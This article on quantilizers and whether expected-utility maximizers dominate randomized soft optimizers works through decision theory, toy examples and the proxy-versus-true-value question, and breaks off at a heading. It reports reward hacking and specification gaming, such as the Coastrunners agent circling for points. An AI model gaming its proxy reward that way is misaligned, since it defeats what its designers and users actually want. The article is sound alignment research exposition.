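# Whether quantilizers and other randomized soft optimizers are dominated by expected-utility maximizers

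## What are quantilizers, and what does "dominated" mean?

A quantilizer is a decision rule for artificial agents. An agent using it picks at random among the higher-scoring actions that a trusted source, usually a human, might plausibly have taken, whereas a conventional agent takes whichever action scores highest on its goal. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appears in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a collection of workshop papers from AAAI, the main American association for AI research.

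Taylor meant the rule to protect against agents that pursue a badly written goal too well. Critics answer that it loses value, because an agent that can find the best action has no reason to risk taking a worse one. They call quantilizers dominated or incoherent, and often both. Whether they are right depends on what those two words mean and on whose goal we use to evaluate the agent's actions.

### Expected utility and maximizers

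Critics judge quantilizers by expected utility theory. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and its expected utility is the average of the utilities weighted by those probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but encumbered. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 4 is less than 5, the walker should carry the umbrella according to the theory.

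An agent can also randomize over its own actions, for example by rolling a die. It then faces a lottery over actions, in which it takes each action a with probability P(a). Its expected utility is the sum of P(a) × U(a) over all actions, where U(a) is the expected utility of a. A maximizer takes an action with the highest expected utility, so it doesn't need to randomize, though it may do so to break a tie.

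### The problem Taylor wanted to solve

The umbrella calculation is only as good as the utilities that go into it. People who build AI systems can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a proxy utility U that it can compute, in place of the true value V, which they want but the agent cannot compute. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market. If its utility function leaves out market crashes, the agent has no reason to avoid causing one. Milder failures of this kind have already occurred. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) describes a learning system that played the boat-racing game Coastrunners for points. It steered in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race.

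A measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the measure. This general pattern is called Goodhart's law. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A generator produces each of its first two outputs 49% of the time and its third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature that the third output has in abundance, and the proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Someone who sampled from the generator would find the proxy quite informative, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third rarely appears. But a maximizer would pick the third output every time, because it has the highest proxy score even though it is the least acceptable.

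The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same thing in the training of current AI models. Early on, high proxy reward correlates with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward kinds of output that were rare in the data behind the proxy, where the proxy no longer tracks quality. A somewhat better proxy may not fix this. In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable maximizer of expected proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy with an astronomical number of bits.

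If the proxy works for ordinary actions and fails for extraordinary ones, a natural response is to optimize less, but "optimize less" is hard to define. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, presents quantilization as a formal version of "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much".

### How a quantilizer chooses

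Besides the proxy, a quantilizer needs a base distribution γ and a fraction q, where 0 < q ≤ 1. The base distribution is a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. The agent ranks all actions by expected proxy utility, best first, and goes down the list adding up their probabilities under γ until the total reaches q. It discards everything below that point and samples from the rest in proportion to γ. An action a above the cut therefore gets probability γ(a)/q. If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action gets the remaining probability.

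The "top 10%" in this definition means the top tenth of γ's probability, not a tenth of the actions on the list or the actions that score within 10% of the best. In the three-output example, the top half for a quantilizer with q = 0.5 consists of all of the third output's probability (0.02) and nearly all of the first's (0.48). It picks the bad output 4% of the time and the best one 96% of the time, for an average acceptability of 0.88, against 0.4 for the maximizer and about 0.74 for the unaltered generator. With q = 0.02 it loses this advantage, because the top 2% consists of the bad output alone. At q = 1 a quantilizer imitates γ, and as q shrinks toward 0 it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have some probability under γ.

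One can run the rule without listing every action by drawing a large batch of actions from γ, scoring each one, and choosing at random among the best-scoring fraction q. When q is tiny, this takes a lot of computation because almost every draw is discarded.

Taylor's case for the rule rests on a limit to how far it can stray from γ. The probability that a quantilizer takes an action, divided by the action's probability under γ, is called the probability ratio, and it is at most 1/q. A 0.1-quantilizer is therefore never more than ten times as likely as the trusted source to take any action. The hidden cost c of an action is U − V, the amount by which the proxy overrates it. If this is never negative, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of γ. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most ten times that of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer,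 whose expected cost is at most a hundred times that of γ. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on cost does better by the proxy.

This helps only if γ itself is fairly safe, so the argument assumes that actions drawn from γ have an expected hidden cost of at most k. Carey's rationale is that a good teacher who leaves a requirement out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations. For example, a human driver who never mentions pedestrians still steers around them, and an agent that stays close to what the driver does inherits some of that care. Nobody has to know which actions are bad. Demski and Garrabrant compare γ to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe.

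An earlier proposal was the satisficer, which accepts any action whose expected utility clears some threshold. An old worry is that a satisficer could clear the threshold by building a maximizer and handing over to it. In MIRI's account, a quantilizer can avoid this problem as long as γ makes such a handover improbable. Similarly, an agent meant to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by spreading some other terminal illness, but a quantilizer will seldom do this because few humans would.

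MIRI acknowledged that a quantilizer's performance depends heavily on the choice of γ. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Demski and Garrabrant add that lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a buildable design. That is a little strong, since Carey trained working approximations by having agents imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

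### Related rules

Quantilizers are one kind of soft optimizer, a rule that favours high-scoring actions without always taking the highest. Softmax chooses each action with probability proportional to γ(a) × exp(U(a)/β). A large β keeps the agent close to γ, and a small β concentrates it on the top scores, as *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates for what it calls a Boltzmann optimizer. A KL-penalized policy maximizes expected proxy utility minus β times its KL divergence from γ, which is the average logarithm of the probability ratio. Best-of-n sampling draws n actions from γ and takes the one with the highest proxy score. This keeps the probability ratio at or below n but does not make the rule safe. In a five-output example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), this kind of selection first raises true reward and then ruins it.

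β alone does not limit how much more often softmax takes an action than γ does. If a rare action has a high enough proxy score, softmax will take it nearly every time, whereas a quantilizer will take it at most 1/q times as often as γ does.

### Three different charges

The mildest objection to a quantilizer is that it achieves less expected utility than a maximizer. Whether this is true depends on which utility function is used. If it is U, the proxy that both agents compute, the quantilizer's expected utility is never higher than the maximizer's. If it is V, the true utility, the comparison depends on harms that neither agent can see.

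Domination is a stronger criticism than having a lower expected utility, and it doesn't depend on averages. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control. An option is dominated if some single alternative does at least as well in every state considered possible and better in at least one. Leaving the umbrella at home has a lower expected utility than taking it, 4 against 5, but it isn't dominated, because on a dry day the walker gets 10 without the umbrella and 5 with it. One option can also dominate another when neither has an expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), discusses two coin-tossing games whose payoffs alternate between such large gains and losses that neither game has an expected value. One game dominates the other because it pays a dollar more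 however the coin falls.

For a quantilizer, the relevant states are the possible assignments of hidden cost to actions. Anyone who claims that a maximizer dominates a quantilizer must specify which assignments they consider possible. Someone who is certain that the proxy is perfect considers only one possible, in which no action has a hidden cost.

An agent is incoherent, in the sense relevant here, if its preferences don't fit any utility function. This is a much stronger claim than saying that they don't fit U. An agent that faithfully maximizes the number of paperclips is coherent, even though the results would have very low utility by most people's utility functions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford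 Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the axioms as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Continuity says that if one lottery lies between two others in preference, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. Independence says that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, doesn't change which side the agent prefers.

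Some people confuse domination with incoherence because of a well-known argument that links them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a diner with circular preferences among pizza toppings. The diner pays a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple, keeps trading up, and ends with the original mushroom slice and one cent less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, since keeping the slice and the cent would have been strictly better. Showing that every agent without a utility function is open to the same kind of loss would take a theorem, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *there are no coherence theorems* that none of the results people usually cite establishes this. An agent could also satisfy the axioms of Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences,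 and still be indifferent between an act and another that dominates it. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* reports that dominated acts in Savage's theory usually have the same expected utility as some of the acts that dominate them.

### A ten-action example

A toy case is enough to test all three charges. An agent has ten possible actions, a1 to a10. The trusted distribution γ gives each a probability of 0.1. The proxy gives a1 a score of 10, a2 9, and so on down to 1 for a10.

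| Action | Probability under γ | Proxy score U | Maximizer's probability | 0.3-quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1/3 |
| a2 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 1/3 |
| a3 | 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| a4 to a10 | 0.1 each | 7 down to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The maximizer takes a1. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 keeps the top three actions, whose probabilities under γ add up to 0.3, and takes a1, a2 or a3 with probability 1/3 each.

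The true value of each action is its proxy score minus a hidden cost of zero or more. The agent does not know the hidden costs, only that their expected value under γ is at most k = 0.5. With ten equally likely actions, the hidden costs therefore add up to at most 5. They might be spread evenly, at 0.5 per action, which would leave the proxy's ranking intact. Or any one of the ten actions might have a hidden cost of 5 while the other nine have none.

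## Why can randomizing never raise expected utility?

In the ten-action example, the maximizer gets a proxy score of 10. The 0.3-quantilizer gets 10, 9 or 8 with equal probability, so it averages 9. No value of q, and no other way of mixing the ten actions, can raise the average above 10, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The case against quantilizers starts from this arithmetic, which is correct but rests on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

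### The proof

Let U* be the expected utility of the best available action, and suppose an agent takes each action a with probability P(a). Since the probabilities add up to 1, its expected utility falls short of U* by

U* − Σ P(a) × U(a) = Σ P(a) × (U* − U(a)).

No term on the right can be negative, because no probability is below zero and no action beats the best one. The shortfall is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only if every action the agent might take ties for best. For the 0.3-quantilizer, the shortfall is 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. If a1, a2 and a3 all scored 10, randomizing among them would neither raise nor lower the quantilizer's expected utility.

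The same holds for the true value V. Whatever the hidden costs are, some single action has a V at least as high as the quantilizer's expected V, though an agent that cannot compute V may be unable to identify that action.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, a paper for the philosophy journal *Mind*, puts the point more generally. Suppose a function W assigns a value to every probability distribution over actions, including those that give a single action probability 1. W is convex if, for any two distributions δ1 and δ2 and any r between 0 and 1,

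W(rδ1 + (1 − r)δ2) ≤ rW(δ1) + (1 − r)W(δ2).

If a value function W is convex, a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of the things mixed. Every randomized choice is a mixture of single actions, so under a convex W it cannot be worth more than the best of them. Expected utility is convex because the expected utility of a mixture always equals that weighted average. Randomizing can therefore be strictly better only under a value function that isn't convex. Even that may not be enough, since a non-convex function can still have its highest value at a single action.

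Judging choices by their worst case gives a simple non-convex function. Suppose a bettor wins 1 for correctly calling whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails. Either call could be wrong and win nothing, so each has a worst case of 0. A bettor who flips a second fair coin to decide the call wins 1/2 on average whichever side the hidden coin shows, so the mixture has a better worst case than either call alone. The guarantee that defenders of quantilizers care about is also a worst case, taken over hidden costs.

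### Yudkowsky's case against noise

In 2008 Yudkowsky generalized the averaging argument into the thesis that "noise hath no power". *Worse Than Random* applies it to search, where blind guessing needs about 4,096 tries to produce a one-in-4,096 result. On this view, mutation in evolution is random, and selection explains the trends. Similarly, a quantilizer's improvement over random sampling comes from selection. In the ten-action example, sampling from γ gives an average score of 5.5. Discarding the bottom seven actions raises the average to 9, which is still one point below the score of the best action because the quantilizer chooses randomly among the remaining three.

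Yudkowsky's follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), examines an example from machine learning where a proof seems to show that randomizing helps. The algorithm combines the yes-or-no predictions of n experts, which may be programs. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. On each round, the algorithm adds up the weights of the experts behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. Once the correct answer is known, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong.

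Suppose the best expert makes m mistakes. Its weight ends at (1/2)^m, so the total weight is at least that much. But whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is therefore at most n × (3/4)^M. Together the two bounds give

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n).

A randomized version answers "yes" with probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes". If a fraction F of the weight is behind the wrong answer in a round, the chance of a mistake is F and the total weight is multiplied by 1 − F/2. The expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of which is wrong 10 times, the deterministic version makes at most about 34 mistakes, and the randomized version makes at most about 19 in expectation.

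When three quarters of the weight is on "yes", the randomized version still answers "no" a quarter of the time, which should seem strange because "no" seems the worse bet. It learns nothing by doing so, since both versions get the same feedback whatever they answer and their weights change in the same way.

Yudkowsky attributes the difference between the two guarantees to their assumptions about the opponent. The deterministic bound allows for an environment in which barely more than half the weight is wrong whenever the algorithm errs, and no expert is wrong on any other round, so the algorithm learns nothing from those rounds. Arranging this would take something like an adversary who knows the weights. The randomized bound allows for the same adversary but assumes that it cannot foresee the random draws. If the adversary gets a copy of the random string in advance, the better bound no longer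 holds, even though the algorithm makes the same predictions as before.

Yudkowsky therefore predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems, as long as some of the experts beat chance. A reader simulated independent experts and reported in the comments that the deterministic version did do better, and that both versions made far fewer mistakes than their bounds allowed.

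Yudkowsky also objects, less convincingly, that a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes, since someone might find a tighter bound for its rival. That is true in general, but against an adversary the gap between the bounds here isn't just the result of a loose proof. Suppose one expert always answers "yes", another always answers "no", and an adversary who can predict the deterministic algorithm makes each of its answers wrong. After 100 rounds the algorithm has made 100 mistakes and the better expert at most 50, so no proof could bring the deterministic bound below twice the best expert's mistakes. Ignoring the experts and flipping a coin that the adversary can't see would average 50 mistakes.

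The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar reply in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. He agreed that randomness never helps on average once the probability distribution over inputs is fixed, citing the convexity argument. Randomness can still help in the worst case. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits has exactly 250 1s, all in the left half or all in the right, and the task is to find out which. A deterministic search may have to read 251 bits, because some input has a 0 in each of the first 250 places it looks. A search that picks places at random finds a 1 about once in four looks on any input, and a single 1 shows with certainty which half contains them all.

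Yudkowsky did not dispute this, but wanted people to stop saying "in the worst case" and say instead that they were assuming an adversarial superintelligence that could read everything in the agent's mind except the random bits. Aaronson accepted the description. He said computer scientists make this assumption because they don't presume to know which inputs will turn up, and that it doesn't require believing in an actual enemy. Another commenter mentioned quicksort, a standard sorting method that is very slow on some lists. Those lists are common in practice even without an adversary, and choosing the method's splitting points at random protects against them.

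The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how often it makes sense to reason without a single distribution over inputs. Randomizing doesn't help when there is such a distribution, but it can help a great deal against an opponent who can anticipate everything except the random bits.

### What the proof assumes

The proof makes three assumptions, each of which can fail. First, it assumes that each action a has one expected utility, U(a), which requires a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Second, it assumes that U(a) is the same whether the agent picks a outright or by rolling a die. Third, it assumes that the agent can carry out any plan, which requires enough memory to know how far along the plan it is.

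An agent may lack a probability distribution because it has had no time to form one. Icard gives the example of a footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who may be shrewder. The kicker could reason that the goalkeeper expects a shot to the right, then that the goalkeeper expects the kicker to think of this, and so on without end. Choosing a side at random gives at least an even chance of picking the correct one, and the kicker can't easily find a better guarantee in a second or two. Icard advises randomizing if time has run out and the best-looking option involves randomizing.

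This is a fairly weak defence of randomness, as Icard acknowledges by calling it "banal but unassailable". If the kicker thinks the goalkeeper is even slightly more likely to dive left, shooting right is strictly better than tossing a coin. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that every randomized method has a better nonrandomized alternative that takes more thought, and the penalty kick is a good example. The defence would be stronger if an agent with unlimited time could reasonably decline to settle on one probability distribution, a question that theories of ambiguity address.

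The way an agent chooses can also change what its actions are worth. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors learns the player's probabilities before making a throw. A player who is certain to throw rock will lose to paper, and any other certain throw will lose too. A player who gives each throw a probability of 1/3 will win as often as lose. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, rock is worth −1 to the player who is certain to throw it and 0 to the player who rolls a fair die and gets rock. U(rock) therefore depends on the player's probabilities, so the sum of P(a) × U(a) is not an average of fixed values.

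Yudkowsky accepts this exception, noting that the same sequence of throws can be good when it comes from a quantum noise source and bad when it comes from a predictable algorithm. Similarly, if a regulator rejects every medical trial that did not assign patients at random, random assignment is valuable even if it does not improve the evidence. The exception covers a quantilizer only if the hidden costs depend on the rule the agent uses. If those costs were already in place before the designers chose a rule, nothing has anticipated the quantilizer, and the proof applies to it in full.

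### The absent-minded driver

Limited memory is the most surprising exception, because it needs neither an opponent nor any doubt about the probabilities. The standard example is a driver who passes up to two exits on the way home. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in 1997, and the LessWrong post *the absent minded driver* describes the version that Aumann, Hart and Perry use in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one.

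With a working memory the driver would pass the first exit, take the second and get 4. Without one, there are only two deterministic policies. Always leaving gives 0, and always continuing gives 1. Now suppose the driver continues with probability p at each exit, using a fresh random draw each time. The chance of passing both is p², and the chance of passing the first and leaving at the second is p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is

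p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver does a third better by randomizing than by following the best deterministic policy.

The gain comes from a route that neither deterministic policy can produce. With p = 2/3, the driver leaves at the first exit 1/3 of the time and passes both exits 4/9 of the time. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the driver continues once and then leaves, which is worth 4. Tossing a single coin before setting off, to choose between always leaving and always continuing, would not help, because the expected payoff would only be an average of 0 and 1, as the proof requires. The driver has to randomize separately at each exit, which makes the expected payoff quadratic in p rather than linear.

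A commenter on *the absent minded driver* took the example as a refutation of Yudkowsky's claim that removing the randomness can improve any randomized algorithm. That seems right for agents like the driver. The averaging argument is that at least one possible outcome of the random draws must do as well as their average. For the driver, the best outcome is "continue, then leave", but the driver can't follow that as a rule because he never knows which exit comes next.

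Piccione and Rubinstein also found it paradoxical that a driver who stops to think at an exit, unsure which one it is, seems to have reason to abandon the plan made at the start. Aumann and colleagues argue that there is no inconsistency. The dispute does not affect the calculation made before the journey.

### Randomness as a substitute for memory

Icard argues that the driver's predicament is common, because any agent receives far more data than it can store. Suppose an agent watches repeated tosses of a coin and has to guess whether it lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. The agent has just two internal states, one for each guess. The best deterministic design starts by guessing 99%, switches to 90% at the first tails, and never switches back. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses and 57% after 200. By 500 it is barely better than chance,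 since even the 99% coin will almost certainly have landed tails at least once.

Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover showed around 1970 that adding randomness fixes this. The randomized agent also moves to the 90% guess when it sees tails, but after each later heads it has about a 3% chance of moving back. From a few dozen tosses onward, it is right at least 77% of the time. A deterministic agent could match this accuracy by counting heads, but it would need more than two states.

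Icard also describes a motorist who will meet 35 stop signs on empty roads. A patrol officer has a 10% chance of watching each sign, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car, so each stop adds more wear than the one before. A motorist who keeps count should stop at 32 signs and skip three, for an expected cost of about 27.1. A motorist who can't remember earlier signs expects to pay about 28.1 by always stopping and 71 by never stopping. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 lowers the expected cost to about 27.4, which recovers most of the loss from forgetting.

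Icard's last example gives the argument less support. A restaurant owner wants to estimate how many different customers came in over a year but has no room to store a list of them. No deterministic method with so little memory is approximately correct for every possible sequence of customers, but a method that starts by choosing a random function is. That advantage concerns the worst case, however. If the owner had a probability distribution over sequences, some fixed function would do at least as well on average as the random choice. The driver, the coin watcher and the motorist, by contrast, know all the relevant probabilities and still gain from randomizing.

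Designers sometimes have reason to build agents that forget. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) mentions AI agents designed to give up certain information, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it learned about the people it rejects. Both papers also mention testing AI agents in simulation before release.

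Forgetfulness can give an agent a reason to randomize, but that isn't by itself a reason to quantilize. A maximizer that can choose among randomized policies will choose p = 2/3 in the driver's problem, because that policy has the highest expected utility, 4/3. Suppose γ describes a human driver who continues half the time at each exit. A quantilizer with q = 1 would copy this driver and get 1.25 on average. That is more than the 1 a maximizer would get if its designers had forbidden it to randomize, but less than the 4/3 it would get if it could set its own p.

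## Is the quantilizer dominated in proxy score or in true value?

If an agent has a working memory and no opponent can anticipate it, the averaging argument applies to it in full. Critics conclude that a maximizer dominates a quantilizer. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. One rule for choosing actions is better than another if it always yields at least as much of what the agent should maximize, and sometimes yields more.
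2. What the agent should maximize is its utility function, U.
3. No random choice among actions has a higher expected U than the best single action.
4. A quantilizer chooses at random from a slice of actions, and some of them usually have a lower U than the best one.
5. Therefore a maximizer is better than a quantilizer.

Premises 3 and 4 are arithmetic, and premise 1 is hard to dispute. The weak point is premise 2, that the agent should maximize its utility function. It sounds obvious only because "utility function" can mean either the agent's proxy U or the designers' true value V.

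In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that anyone who applies decision theory to a real problem faces a dilemma over which function to maximize. A function broad enough to capture everything people value is too complicated to write down. People can write down a narrow one, such as money, but under plausible assumptions an agent that keeps maximizing it will eventually make things worse.

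### From proxy score to true value

Let a* be the action with the highest proxy score. Since V = U − c, the maximizer's lead over a quantilizer in expected true value is

[U(a*) − average U of the slice] − [c(a*) − average c of the slice],

where the averages use the quantilizer's probabilities. The averaging argument proves that the first bracket is never negative, but it has no bearing on the second. The maximizer gets more true value only if its extra proxy score is larger than its extra hidden cost, so the critics' conclusion carries over to V only if U is trustworthy at its own maximum.

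In the ten-action example the first bracket is 10 − 9 = 1. Suppose a1 has a hidden cost of x and the other actions have none. The second bracket is then x − x/3, and the quantilizer pulls ahead once x exceeds 1.5. The cost bound of k = 0.5 allows a single action to have a hidden cost as large as 5, which gives the following true values:

| Action with a hidden cost of 5 | Maximizer | 0.3-quantilizer |
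|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| a1 | 5 | 7.33 |
| a2 or a3 | 10 | 7.33 |
| Any one of a4 to a10 | 10 | 9 |

Neither rule dominates the other in true value. The maximizer does better when no action has a hidden cost, but the quantilizer does better when a1 has one, because its expected true value is then the average of 5, 9 and 8, or about 7.3.

No other mixture of the ten actions dominates the 0.3-quantilizer either. Suppose a mixture's average score is g higher than the quantilizer's when there are no hidden costs. A cost of 5 on an action reduces that lead by five times the extra probability the mixture gives the action. To do at least as well as the quantilizer in every state, the mixture can therefore give no action more than g/5 of extra probability. The best change within this limit moves g/5 from a3 to a1 and another g/5 from a3 to a2, which raises the average score by 3g/5. This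 is less than g unless g is zero, in which case no action gets extra probability and the mixture is the quantilizer itself.

Some quantilizers are dominated, including the one with q = 0.4. It draws from a1 to a4 and gets 8.5 when there are no hidden costs, or 7.25 when one of those four has a cost of 5. The 0.3-quantilizer does better in every row of the table, though only by 7.33 to 7.25 when the cost is on one of the top three. Every other set of hidden costs within the bound is a weighted average of these cases, so the 0.3-quantilizer does better there too. The problem is the choice of q rather than randomization, since the 0.3-quantilizer also randomizes.

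Being undominated is a fairly weak condition, and the maximizer meets it too, because nothing else gets 10 when there are no hidden costs. If a cost of 5 is equally likely to be on any of the ten actions, the maximizer averages 9.5 and the 0.3-quantilizer only 8.5. The quantilizer has the higher expected true value only if the probability that the cost is on a1 is above 0.37, assuming the other nine actions share the rest equally.

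### Why hidden costs might gather at the top

Neth studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that gives one reason to expect hidden harms among the highest-scoring actions. The proxy counts some valuable features of the world and ignores others, and all of them depend on the same limited resources. If optimization settles on a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every ignored feature is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could take resources from an ignored feature and use them to raise the proxy further.

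Suppose the true value of a state is its happiness x plus its beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A maximizer that can measure only happiness pushes x to about 4.25 and y to 0, for a true value of about 4.25. The best state splits resources evenly and has a true value of about 6.64. Whether the maximizer does worse than leaving things alone depends on the starting state. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started with 2 of each.

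Neth argues that maximizing a proxy eventually leaves us worse off if some feature the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. This condition seems plausible for a world that already contains a fair amount of most things people value. However, it applies only to the end of the process, and Neth accepts that maximizing a proxy can improve things for a while.

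A proxy that is unreliable at its maximum can therefore still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that some proxy improves on present performance if a soft constraint keeps the agent close enough to a random choice among policies that don't depend on the proxy. This holds however little information the designers convey about the true reward. The theorem requires some of the proxy-independent policies to be better than others, and it doesn't guarantee that the designers will find such a proxy.

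### Lower expected proxy score is not domination

A quantilizer can have lower expected utility than the maximizer without being dominated, even when both are judged by the proxy U, just as leaving the umbrella at home had lower expected utility but wasn't dominated. Suppose a1 scores 20 in a boom and 0 in a slump, with each equally likely, while a2 and a3 always score 9 and 8. The maximizer still takes a1, for an expected score of 10. The 0.3-quantilizer still has an expected score of 9, but it averages 12.33 in a boom and 5.67 in a slump. The maximizer doesn't dominate it because the quantilizer scores higher in a slump.

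In the original example the scores are certain, and the maximizer dominates in proxy score. This doesn't depend on the exact scores. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) uses the standard concept of stochastic dominance, in which one lottery dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that ranks the options in a given order. Taking a1 for certain stochastically dominates drawing from a1, a2 and a3, as long as a1 ranks first. The critics therefore don't need U to equal V, only for both functions to rank the same action first. But a hidden cost of 5 drops a1 to joint fifth place in true value, so the result no longer favours taking it.

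### Is the argument circular?

Anyone who thinks U may fail at its maximum will reject premise 2, so the argument can't persuade the people it is aimed at. It begs the question against Taylor, who proposed quantilizers because the utility functions designers write leave things out. It isn't strictly circular, since premise 2 doesn't mention quantilizers and someone could hold it for independent reasons.

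The dispute is about which agent to build, and the people deciding that want V. A critic might defend premise 2 by pointing out that U is the agent's only goal. That may settle what an existing maximizer will do, but it doesn't settle which agent to build.

Another defence is that designers needn't write down a utility function, because any agent that satisfies the axioms of decision theory already maximizes one. Neth replies that this provides "extremely thin normative guidance", because an AI system could satisfy all the axioms and still kill everyone.

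Defenders of quantilizers also beg the question if they simply assume that the top-scoring action causes great hidden harm. They need some evidence about which actions cause such harm.

### Putting the doubts inside the agent

To make their best reply, defenders of the maximizer have to give up premise 2 as stated. They would argue that designers who doubt U should build their doubts into the agent's utility function or its beliefs, and have it maximize the resulting expected utility.

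Stuart Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an example in which people care about five known variables and 100 unknown ones among 1,000 candidates. An agent that maximizes only the five known variables puts its whole budget of 1,000 into them and leaves everything else at zero. If the goal is instead the average of all 105 variables, the agent doesn't know which 100 candidates to include, but it can compute an expected value. It then puts some of its budget into the candidates too, though almost nothing into a few "stiff" ones that take 40 times as much to raise.

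Armstrong's last version sets the goal as the value of the lowest of the 105 variables, to reflect the idea that losing any one thing people care about would be very bad. Once there are about 40 stiff variables, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent looks after all 1,005. The agent behaves very cautiously even though it is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. But it had to start with a complete list of candidate variables, and Armstrong acknowledges that producing one is a serious challenge.

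*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2021) turns this into a general argument. Someone who prefers a cautious rule, such as maximizing the minimum over several utility functions, should have a reason to think it will work better. The designers can add that reason to a weighted average of the utility functions, where the agent can also trade it off against other things. A commenter objected with an example in which an enemy places landmines to catch a vehicle. If the driver can't predict where the mines are, the best strategy in game theory may be to choose the route at random, which looks more like worst-case reasoning than averaging.

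Anyone who makes this reply stops defending the agent that maximizes U, because they agree that it ignores something important. The reply also restores only the claim about expected value, not the claim about domination. Suppose an agent believes that a1 has a hidden loss of 5 with probability 0.4, and that otherwise the loss is equally likely to be on any of the other nine actions. The expected values are then 8 for a1, 8.11 for the 0.3-quantilizer and 8.67 for a2. The agent should take a2, which beats both the original maximizer and the quantilizer in expected value. But a2 does not dominate the quantilizer, because if the loss is on a2, the agent gets 4 while the quantilizer averages 7.33.

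How much the agent gains by taking a2 depends on the quality of its beliefs. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, grants that maximizing is best if the probabilities over possible utility functions are correct or exactly match the designers' beliefs, but doubts that any real system will meet either condition. A weighted average of imperfect utility functions is itself imperfect, and strong optimization could exploit its errors too. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a 2023 research programme, agrees that maximizing would be optimal with ideal beliefs, and that maximizing with estimated beliefs recreates the original problem one level up. The team still hopes that the remaining gap will be smaller. Better beliefs should help, but averaging alone doesn't guarantee that they help enough to make a maximizer the better choice.

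### When a quantilizer fails too

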